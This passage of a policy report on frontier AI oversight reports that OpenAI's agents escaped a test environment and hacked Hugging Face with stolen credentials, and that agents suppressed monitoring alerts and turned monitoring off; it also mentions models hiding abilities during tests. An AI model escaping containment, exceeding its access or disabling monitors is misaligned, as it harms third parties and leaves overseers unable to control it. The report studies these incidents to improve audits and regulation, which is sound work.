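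Broad old laws also give enforcers wide discretion. In the same month as the Hugging Face attack, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement warning that designing chatbots to avoid discriminatory outputs could count as an unfair or deceptive practice. It suggested that complying with Colorado's law against AI discrimination might expose a company to federal liability. California, by contrast, is using a similar ban on unfair and fraudulent practices to demand more safeguards. Developers can't easily predict what such laws require of them, and those requirements could change with a new government.

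### Which oversight tasks anyone performed

The Hugging Face incident can be checked against the six tasks that any system of oversight has to cover.

| Task | Who did it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain information | Hugging Face and OpenAI published accounts; California issued a subpoena | Accounts from 16 July; subpoena on 30 September |
| Set standards | OpenAI set its own rules for the test; no public standard for containing a model was being enforced | Before the attack |
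| Test compliance | No public body is known to have inspected the test environment | Not done before the attack |
| Order corrections | OpenAI changed its own safeguards; California asked a court to order changes | From July; request on 16 November |
| Punish | California asked for penalties | Request on 16 November |
| Compensate victims | California asked for restitution of money improperly obtained | Request on 16 November |

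Only the two companies acted quickly. California's first legally binding demand on record came eleven weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, and the lawsuit came four months after the disclosure. That is fast for American litigation but slow when the company kept developing and testing new models in the meantime.

No public body seems to have set a standard or checked compliance with one, though these two tasks could have prevented the attack. The survey of twenty jurisdictions would lead one to expect this. Existing institutions are reasonably good at asking questions after an incident, and some can impose penalties, but hardly any have a reason to look inside a developer's test environment beforehand.

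On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse led by the Treasury Department that helps companies and agencies fix software flaws that AI discovers. It could help a victim repair its systems, but it isn't meant to judge developers. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, left that month after three months, so the federal body with the most relevant expertise had an acting head while officials were working out what had happened.

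Compensation is the easiest task to overlook. Restitution returns money that a business took improperly, and OpenAI probably took none from Hugging Face in the hack. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover what it spent on dealing with the intrusion.

### Whether a dedicated agency would have changed the result

The answer has to be inferred because no American agency had the powers Congress is now considering. It depends on which powers the agency would have had.

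A duty to report within 72 hours, as in the FRONTIER Act, would hardly have changed how fast the world learned about the Hugging Face incident, because the victim went public anyway. It could have mattered much more for the other incidents. If some of the 80 happened before July, a regulator that received the reports would have seen a pattern and had good reason to inspect OpenAI's tests. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI took responsibility, but its reporting system would be voluntary, so OpenAI could still have kept those incidents to itself.

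An agency under the FRONTIER Act might have lacked the power to act on those reports. It could issue emergency orders only for imminent catastrophes, and a few escapes from test environments, with nobody hurt, would probably have fallen well short of that. The SAFE AI draft would have given the government a better chance to act, because it allows binding standards and covers models before release.

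Whether such standards would have worked depends on why the containment failed. Anthropic's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, an error that an inspector with a checklist might catch quickly. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face, so a competent inspector could have approved the environment without foreseeing the breach.

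Evaluators based inside the company might have noticed the escape sooner, but they would have depended partly on the company's monitoring. Johnson reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. In October, according to Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. An official relying on the same monitoring would have seen no sign of a problem.

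In a narrower response to the attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Such rules look like the most useful change for incidents of this kind, because they would apply before anyone was harmed and wouldn't require officials to predict a catastrophe.

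Most of these powers could go to an existing body instead. California could require developers to report every escape to its Office of Emergency Services and let the attorney general's new technologists inspect test environments. A dedicated agency would probably be better at interpreting the reports, because it would have more people who understood them and would see incidents from every developer. But it would need a law requiring companies to send them. New York's new office will have a dedicated staff and a 72-hour reporting deadline from January 2027, but under its present definition of an incident, OpenAI might not have had to tell it about Hugging Face.

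## How a developer's overall governance is assessed

An inspector who visited OpenAI before July 2026 could have checked whether a test environment had an internet connection, but would have learned much less about who had approved the test, whether a worried employee could have stopped it, or what the board knew. Answering those questions requires assessing the developer as an organisation. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, some using only public documents and others requiring access to the company.

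A single promise is enough to compare them. Suppose the developer in the hospital case publishes this in its safety framework:

> We will not deploy a model that can break into a well-defended hospital network on its own unless three safeguards are working: a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking, identity checks on customers who need hacking tools, and constant monitoring for misuse.

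### What a model test leaves out

Testers can find out whether the model can break into such a network, and so whether the promise applies. They can also try to get past the filter. But testing the model would not reveal whether the monitoring team is one person who works only during the day, or whether the chief executive can launch the model anyway.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives other examples. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds a powerful model. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Its executives might quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such things.

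Some dangers come from how a company combines its models. One model might be very good at acting on its own but lack dangerous knowledge of biology, while a weaker model has that knowledge. Each could pass a test alone, and the risk would appear only if the company used them together. A developer might also use a model internally, for example to trade on financial markets, and the risk would then depend partly on the other systems and staff involved.

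### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should target large AI developers, an approach they call entity-based regulation. The law would apply to a company because of the company's own characteristics, and would impose duties covering its conduct as a whole. Their sample rule applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

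One argument for assessing a developer's overall governance draws on a contrast between drugs and banking. Once a pill has reached the pharmacy, its maker can rarely make it more dangerous. A bank can make a safe product risky overnight through mismanagement, so regulators supervise the whole bank. AI developers are more like banks in this respect, because they keep changing their models after launch. This is another weakness in the comparison with the FDA.

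The usual alternative is to regulate any model whose training took more than a set amount of computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan think computing power is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did better at maths and coding partly by spending longer on each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at those tasks, though its training almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Officials would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing power used to generate training data, and developers could exploit those rules to stay under the threshold.

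The same threshold may eventually cover too many models. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, cites a projection by Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Governments could instead regulate any model that showed a dangerous ability, but that would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. The public currently depends on developers to look for them.

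An entity-based law would also close a gap in the hospital promise. If the developer gradually updates an old model until it can break into hospitals, its lawyers might argue that it never "deployed a model" with that ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest requiring developers to report regularly on major new capabilities in anything they are training, storing or running, so that nobody has to decide when an update becomes a new model.

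One objection is that companies would dodge the rule by splitting up. A developer planning to spend $1.8 billion could become two firms that each spent $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that a split would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers.

If many small companies could cheaply build a model able to attack hospitals, a $1 billion spending threshold would miss most of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this problem, though they recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient. The Center for Data Innovation points out that developers can derive a capable model from an existing one without a large training run. It raises this as an objection to computing thresholds, but the objection applies equally to a spending threshold.

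The FRONTIER Act mixes the two approaches by combining a computing threshold with tests of revenue and spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step. They deliberately don't specify the duties, which could range from publishing information to the constant inspections nuclear plants face. Whatever the duties are, someone still has to judge how well a company is run.

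### Scorecards based on public information

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies, mostly using public information. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. The latest edition came out in July 2026 but covers evidence only up to 3 June, so it does not consider the attack on Hugging Face.

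The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, which they sorted into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Whether outsiders test models before release |
| Current harms | 9 | How models do on public safety benchmarks |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether crossing a risk threshold triggers a specific response |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that could exceed human abilities |
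| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Whether the company reports serious incidents to governments |

They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. The other four did not, though xAI had replied in the past.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, each covering only the domains they knew about. The institute averaged their grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Cs and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

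These letter grades are less precise than they look. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so its drop from a C+ in the previous edition could reflect a slightly harsher mark from one expert.

The institute's rules also let the experts decide how much each indicator counts within a domain. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and the other covers the company's legal structure and mandate. A company might have an excellent structure, worth an A (4 points), but no whistleblower protection, worth an F (0 points). An expert who weighted the four indicators equally would give it 1.0, a D, while one who gave structure 70% of the weight would give it 2.8, a B-.

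Some indicators are only loosely related to how well a company is run. One records whether the company answered the institute's survey, and another whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could have a strong board and careful engineers and still disagree with that statement.

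To assess the hospital promise, a grader would read the framework, look for published results of hacking tests, and check whether news reports contradicted the company. The grader couldn't see whether anyone was watching the monitoring screens. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. It can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

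Public evidence can still expose serious gaps in a company's oversight. The institute recounts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was pressed on the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he didn't know how the system had been used, which no benchmark would have revealed, but maintained that the use didn't violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

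### Scoring the safety framework

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined much less material in much more detail. The researchers, working at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, read only the frameworks that twelve companies had published. They left out research papers and reports on individual models, partly so that companies wouldn't score better just for publishing more.

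They took 65 criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, gave each a weight, and grouped them into four dimensions that each count for a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification** covers how a company finds known and unknown dangers.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk it will accept and what measurements should trigger action.
- **Risk treatment** covers its safeguards and how it checks that they work.
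- **Risk governance** covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything. They published the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company that disagrees with a score can point to the judgment it thinks is wrong.

The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a high standard and say low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could do much better using provisions that already exist.

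G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. That doesn't make the score wrong, but a grader that helped write a framework is not in the best position to assess it.

The hospital promise would probably do well on some criteria, because it uses the words "will not" and names its safeguards in advance. Scorers gave lower marks for phrases like "may consider". It would do badly on measurement, since it doesn't define "well-defended" or specify how many hacking requests the filter has to block. Stelling and colleagues suggest a target such as attackers getting past a safeguard less than 1% of the time. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% on setting numerical targets like this.

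### How a promise can score well without being kept

A framework score measures what a company has written, as the researchers acknowledge. They recorded whether a company described a process but did not judge its quality. The hospital developer could earn its marks for naming three safeguards even if it never turned on the monitoring.

xAI shows how far apart writing and practice can be. Its August 2025 framework got 75% for committing to tell the public about risks, the joint highest mark. The month before, the company had released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model, despite a promise in its framework to share evaluation results. An earlier draft had also included specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, which Grok 4 exceeded on hacking tests. The final version left those thresholds out.

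Meta is a milder example. The Future of Life Institute gives its whistleblowing policy reasonable marks, but says Meta undermines the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what people can say about the company.

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it. Google DeepMind first said in its framework that it would update its safety arguments through adversarial testing and new threat models. In the next version, it said that it "may" update them if it thought this necessary. Stelling and colleagues say that when a company doesn't explain such changes, outsiders struggle to tell whether they reflect learning or backsliding. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but it explained why, which at least let people argue with its reasons.

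The institute says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as the voluntary system starting to erode before governments had a durable replacement. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says much the same of the three leading developers and blames the lack of any external standard. ARI has a stake in that conclusion because it campaigns for binding rules, but the changes to the frameworks are easy to check.

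Some frameworks allow the developer to relax its own safeguards under certain conditions. Anthropic's 2025 version said the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without them, because its own model would then add little risk. With a similar clause, the hospital developer could launch without monitoring once a rival had done so, and truthfully say that it had followed its framework.

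### Compliance reviews

Somebody has to look inside a company to find out whether it is keeping its promises. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) explain how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own framework. They distinguish this compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough, as an IVO would under the FRONTIER Act.

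A reviewer could break the hospital promise into controls, meaning specific steps that someone at the company either took or didn't:

1. Testers measured the model's hacking ability before launch. The evidence would be dated test logs.
2. Somebody compared the result with the threshold. The reviewer would ask for the written decision and interview the person who made it.
3. All three safeguards were working on launch day. Software records and staff rotas could show this.
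4. A named executive approved the launch after seeing the results. The reviewer would look for a signature and check its date.

Homewood and colleagues describe reviews of very different strength. In the minimalist version, a Big Four accounting firm looks at public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't have to delay any launch. The reviewer might confirm only that a monitoring team exists on paper. In the comprehensive version, an accounting firm and technical experts also examine internal reports, software and monitoring systems every 12 months. The company publishes a summary and delays certain launches until it has fixed any breaches in key areas.

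Reviews can change employees' behaviour before reviewers find anything. Homewood and colleagues cite research finding that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. They also warn that employees may censor themselves. The tester who wrote the hospital memo might confide in a reviewer or avoid writing such a memo again.

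Even a thorough compliance review would not correct a badly written promise. If the developer defines "deploy" as selling to customers, it could let thousands of its staff use the model for months without any of the three safeguards, and the reviewer would have to report full compliance. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic committed to outside reviews roughly once a year but limited them to procedure, so the reviewers wouldn't judge whether the safeguards reduced the danger.

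### Frontier AI audits and assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much broader examination. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against regulations and industry best practice. They would look at internal use of models, information security and how executives make safety decisions. They would need confidential material such as governance records, training details and how the company divides its computing power between projects.

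Audits range from a quick look to an investigation, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice; their baseline for frontier AI |
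| AAL-2 | More about the company as a whole, with more confidential access and less reliance on its word | Their near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | More again, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

At AAL-1, an auditor of the hospital promise might attack the filter but accept the company's word that every customer gets the same one. At AAL-2, the auditor might check that claim against the company's records and interview the engineers. Ruling out a secret, unfiltered version for a favoured customer would probably take AAL-4, which nobody yet knows how to do, so a company could pass the best audit now available and still be hiding something important.

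Audits also go out of date. If the hospital developer changes its filter every week, a yearly report describes a filter that customers no longer use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and they want the conclusion to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, return after a serious incident or a new release, and use software to monitor whatever changes daily.

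Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI, and would benefit if its proposals increased demand for that work. The paper still acknowledges that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, and that the number of auditors has to grow quickly without a fall in quality.

### Internal audit and the board

Internal auditors, employees who check how well a company controls its risks, can in principle see everything, with much less risk of a leak. They work best when they report to the board instead of the managers they check. They could track the hospital model from its first test to its launch, and return a week later to see whether the monitoring was still running. But the company pays them and decides what happens to their reports, so outsiders may never learn what they found.

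Stelling and colleagues found little sign of internal audit in the frameworks. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for it. Microsoft did best, with 50%, because it says its ordinary internal audit covers its framework. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the auditors would assess the risks from AI or only check that staff had followed the procedure.

Boards scored slightly higher. OpenAI scored 90% because its board has a safety committee that can demand information and reverse management's decisions. But the company's leaders can make decisions without its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that assesses risks and recommends what to do. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to override that group. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision, while the board and a separate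 trust receive the reports that inform it.

A board's formal powers matter less if directors learn of a problem too late. An assessor of the hospital promise should ask for board minutes to find out when directors learned that the monitoring wasn't ready. If they learned the day after launch, they could only have reversed the decision after the public had been exposed to its risks. Directors also depend on what executives tell them, so the words "monitoring in place" on a slide could easily satisfy a board that had never met the one employee doing the monitoring.

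### Safety cases

A safety case turns the burden around by making the developer argue, with evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues say safety cases for frontier models usually rest on three kinds of argument:

- **Inability.** The model can't do the dangerous thing. The developer would show that it failed to break into realistic hospital networks. The argument collapses if the testers didn't try hard enough or the model hid its ability.
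- **Control.** The safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has the ability. The developer would show how often attackers got past them.
- **Alignment.** The model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Good behaviour during tests is weak evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested.

The hospital promise applies only to models that have the ability, so the developer would mainly need a control argument. Suppose the filter misses 1 in 100 harmful requests, the identity checks miss 1 in 10 criminals, and the monitoring misses 1 in 10 attacks. If these failures are unrelated, about 1 attempt in 10,000 gets through. But a criminal who has stolen a real customer's account might get past both the identity checks and the monitoring. If those two always failed together, 1 in 1,000 would get through.

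A good safety case states that assumption openly so that a reviewer can challenge it, rather than just multiplying three reassuring numbers. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies fully justified the claim that its safeguards would keep risk within its stated limits. They scored safeguards against loss of control even lower, with a median of 6%, because the frameworks mostly described research the companies hoped to do.

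The developer writes its own safety case and could leave out the tester's memo. Whether the case holds the developer to account therefore depends largely on whether its reader can ask for more evidence and refuse the launch. A licensing agency could do both, but if the only reader is an executive with a launch date to meet, the safety case may merely document a decision already made.

### Evaluators inside the company

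In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised the same. An embedded evaluator could attend the meeting where a manager proposes launching a hospital model with only two of its three safeguards ready, while a yearly reviewer would have to reconstruct that meeting from whatever people wrote down.

Since then, Senator Schiff and the sponsors of the SAFE AI draft have proposed requiring similar access by law. A voluntary arrangement is weaker because the company can set the terms and end it.

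The most important terms of an outside evaluation are who picks the evaluators, which meetings and systems they can see, and whom they can tell about their findings. Even with full access, an evaluator who needs the company's permission to speak is useful mainly to the company. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies and gave all of them zero on whether they commit not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

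Embedded evaluators can still miss things, and being on site was not enough at Lehman Brothers. Managers can have awkward conversations where evaluators won't hear them, and evaluators who share an office with engineers for a year may start to see problems the way the engineers do.

### How the methods compare

The costs in this table are rough comparisons, since a large developer would need a much longer review than a small one.

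| Method | Access | Independence | Cost | Frequency | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public scorecard | Public evidence and a voluntary survey | Outside experts whom the company doesn't choose | Low | Twice a year for the Future of Life Institute | Reputation |
| Framework scoring | The published framework | Outside researchers | Low | Whenever frameworks change | Reputation |
| Compliance review | From public documents to internal software, as agreed | Outside firm, usually hired by the company | Medium | Ideally yearly | From nothing to a delayed launch |
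| Frontier AI audit | Confidential records, staff and models | Outside auditor under conflict-of-interest rules | High | Periodic, and after major changes | Report to the board and sometimes a regulator |
| Internal audit | Potentially everything | Employees, ideally answering to the board | Medium | As often as the company wants | The board can order changes |
| Safety case | Evidence the developer selects | None unless an outsider reviews it | Medium to high | Before a major launch | Depends on who can reject it |
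| Embedded evaluators | Daily contact, on agreed terms | Outsiders who may grow close to the staff | High | Continuous | Depends on the agreement or the law |

The methods that give assessors the best access also create the greatest risk of leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services spotted a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. A leak from an AI developer could expose a model's weights or ways to break into the developer's systems.

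Other industries have practical ways to limit this risk. Reviewers can read sensitive documents in a secure room, see only the parts they need, and leave a record of every file they open. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators, and a redacted version to the public. This is a reasonable compromise, but the public has to trust that nobody used security as an excuse to remove embarrassing parts.

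### Whether the graders agree

Five companies appear in both the Future of Life Institute's index and the study by Stelling and colleagues.

| Company | Future of Life Institute: overall | Its governance grade | Its framework grade | Stelling and colleagues: overall | Their governance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | B- | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | 33% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | C | 20% | 12% |
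| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | 21% | 15% |
| xAI | F | F | D | 16% | 16% |

Both scorecards put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, which is somewhat reassuring. They disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta, but only one point separates the two companies in the framework study. Counting risk treatment twice would have put Google DeepMind ahead, with about 22% to Meta's 21%. AI Lab Watch, a third scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to what each group chose to measure.

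The assessments that agree are also less independent than they look. The institute took its framework indicators, and some of its evidence, from SaferAI. The assessors are also a small group. Robert Trager graded companies for the institute and contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, as did Malcolm Murray, who also worked on the framework study and the paper on compliance reviews. People with similar training who read the same documents could easily miss the same problems.

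Readers can't check how much the graders disagreed. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, and a C could mean that everyone gave a C or that half gave an A and half an F. Stelling and colleagues discussed their scores until few disagreements remained, which probably removed some mistakes, but the final scores don't show how far apart the initial ones were.

A larger problem is the lack of an agreed standard for a good score. When *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) appeared, only four companies had published frameworks and only one other source had proposed criteria for judging them. Anthropic's framework has since received a B- from the institute and 34% from SaferAI. They assessed different versions of it, but the scores probably differ mainly because the institute's experts used their own judgment while SaferAI measured against nuclear power and aviation.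 A regulator that wanted to require "adequate governance" would have to choose between standards like these, and its choice could determine whether a company passed.

### Whether any method predicts incidents

A well-governed developer should have fewer serious incidents, but there is no good public evidence that any of these methods can identify such a developer in advance. Stelling and colleagues explicitly assume that better frameworks are associated with lower risk. They would need data from inside companies to test whether the safeguards work.

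The index published in July 2026 ranked Anthropic and OpenAI first and second. That same month, both disclosed that their models had hacked other companies, which fit poorly with their high rankings. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment, partly because of its wide range of tests, yet its agents escaped during a test.

The rankings could still be right. If one developer has 20 escapes in 10,000 tests and another has five in 500, the first has four times as many incidents, but its rate is 0.2% against the other's 1%. OpenAI and Anthropic also have some of the most capable models, and a low-ranked company might not have disclosed its own escapes.

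A fair study would fix the scores in advance, define incidents the same way for every company, and adjust for how many agents each company runs. Public data isn't nearly good enough for this. If California's complaint is right, a researcher using OpenAI's public figure would have missed about two-thirds of its incidents. The index also covers only nine companies, so one very bad year at one of them could change the result.

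Researchers could start with smaller, more frequent outcomes, such as whether a company publishes a report it promised or fixes a flaw by its own deadline. They wouldn't have to wait for a disaster, and each company would supply many examples. xAI's missing report on Grok 4 suggests that a written commitment may be a poor predictor of even these outcomes.

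## Whether audits change what companies do

A developer's written commitments are worth more if outsiders check them and the developer then behaves differently. Audits of frontier developers are too new and rare to show whether this happens. The best evidence comes from other fields, where researchers have compared auditors' reports with the actual conditions.

### Why auditors go easy on their clients

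The worry that AI developers would hire lenient verifiers applies to auditing in general. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

Suppose an auditor has three clients who each pay $2 million a year, and it would lose one of them by reporting honestly. If it lies, there is a 10% chance that the government finds out and revokes its licence, which would end all $6 million of its yearly income. Lying therefore costs $600,000 on average, compared with $2 million for honesty, so the auditor has a strong financial reason to lie. If the client couldn't fire the auditor, honesty would cost nothing, and even a small chance of getting caught would make lying the more expensive choice.

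### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested this idea in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996, the state's High Court had ordered highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, because government inspections weren't enforcing the pollution limits. An auditor had to visit each plant three times a year, measure its air and water pollution, and send a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

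The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed qualified scientists, could audit at most 15 plants a year, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping at least some measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely looked at them.

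The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that began in 2009. It covered all 473 plants in two regions that had to hire private auditors. They randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a common fund, which was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
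- **Repeat checks.** Engineering colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the study, the researchers sent the colleges to plants under the old system to check how honest ordinary audits were. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the colleges' repeat readings were over it. The auditors' numbers also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

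The reform reduced these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms in Gujarat that worked under both systems at once reported much more truthfully at the plants where the incentives had changed. This counts against some psychologists' argument that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. The firms still weren't perfectly truthful, and suspiciously many of their particle readings fell just below the limit.

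### Whether honest audits reduced pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

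The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the pollution cuts, and most of them remained over the limit.

A good explanation is that a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator's own records show that when it found a plant polluting at up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities less than 10% of the time. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so more than 70% of the time.

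The size of the effect is uncertain. A few control plants had extremely high readings, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell by almost half, to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were genuine. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

The experiment can't show which part of the reform was responsible for the results, because every plant in the reformed group got all of it. There is some evidence that paying for accuracy helped, since reported pollution in that group jumped just as the bonuses started. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges doing the repeat checks might have started colluding with the auditors.

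### What would carry over to AI developers

Random assignment and central payment can be used whatever the auditor measures. A government could charge developers a levy, set the auditors' fees and choose who audits whom. Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act includes government assignment. This system would work less well with so few companies. More than 30 audit firms took part in Gujarat, but with so few frontier developers, a verifier might expect to audit the same one again soon, or hope to work there. Auditors also need time to learn a developer's systems, so each assignment should probably last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated fields such as financial auditing.

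Repeat checks are harder to use in AI audits than in pollution audits. Two teams that sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings. But suppose an auditor tries 1,000 harmful requests on the hospital developer's filter and 10 get through, then a second team tries 1,000 requests of its own and 60 get through. The first team might have lied, but the second might be better at writing requests, or the developer might have changed the filter between the two tests.

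A regulator could reduce this problem by having both teams run the same requests on a saved copy of the model and its filter. If one team still reported 10 and the other 60, the difference would be hard to explain innocently. The comparison would show whether the auditor reported its results honestly, but not whether the requests resembled what a skilled criminal would try.

Auditors can be paid for accuracy only when there is an agreed right answer. They can check logs to establish whether the monitoring was running on launch day, but they have no similar way to establish whether the board took safety seriously enough. The Gujarat reform is therefore a good model for checking test results and records, but a much weaker one for judging a developer's overall governance.

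Plants in Gujarat also knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their pollution controls properly that day. A developer could likewise put extra people on its monitoring team for the week of an audit. Unannounced visits would help, and so would year-round records that the developer can't edit.

### The regulator that inspects company auditors

In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) as a public check on auditors. The year before, the energy company Enron had gone bankrupt after hiding huge debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts while also earning large consulting fees from it.

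The PCAOB is legally a private non-profit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. It decides who may audit public companies, inspects auditors' work, investigates them and can fine them. It doesn't audit companies itself, and companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Commission told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

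Before 2002, the audit profession regulated itself, with firms reviewing each other. Economists had good reasons to doubt that public oversight would work. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, a study of inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), points out that a public overseer can be underfunded, bureaucratic, captured or subject to political pressure. It cites a 2010 complaint that the PCAOB "looks a lot like the system it was designed to replace".

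The effect of inspections is hard to measure within the United States because the PCAOB can inspect every American firm that audits public companies. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, therefore studied foreign companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect their auditors too, but some foreign governments don't allow it, so two foreign companies can follow the same American rules while only one has an auditor that the PCAOB can inspect.

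Lamoreaux found that auditors who could be inspected did better audits. This is encouraging, but the countries that allowed inspections weren't chosen at random. They may also have had better courts or stricter accounting rules, which could explain some of the difference. Researchers also usually have to infer an audit's quality from indirect signs, because they can't redo the audit.

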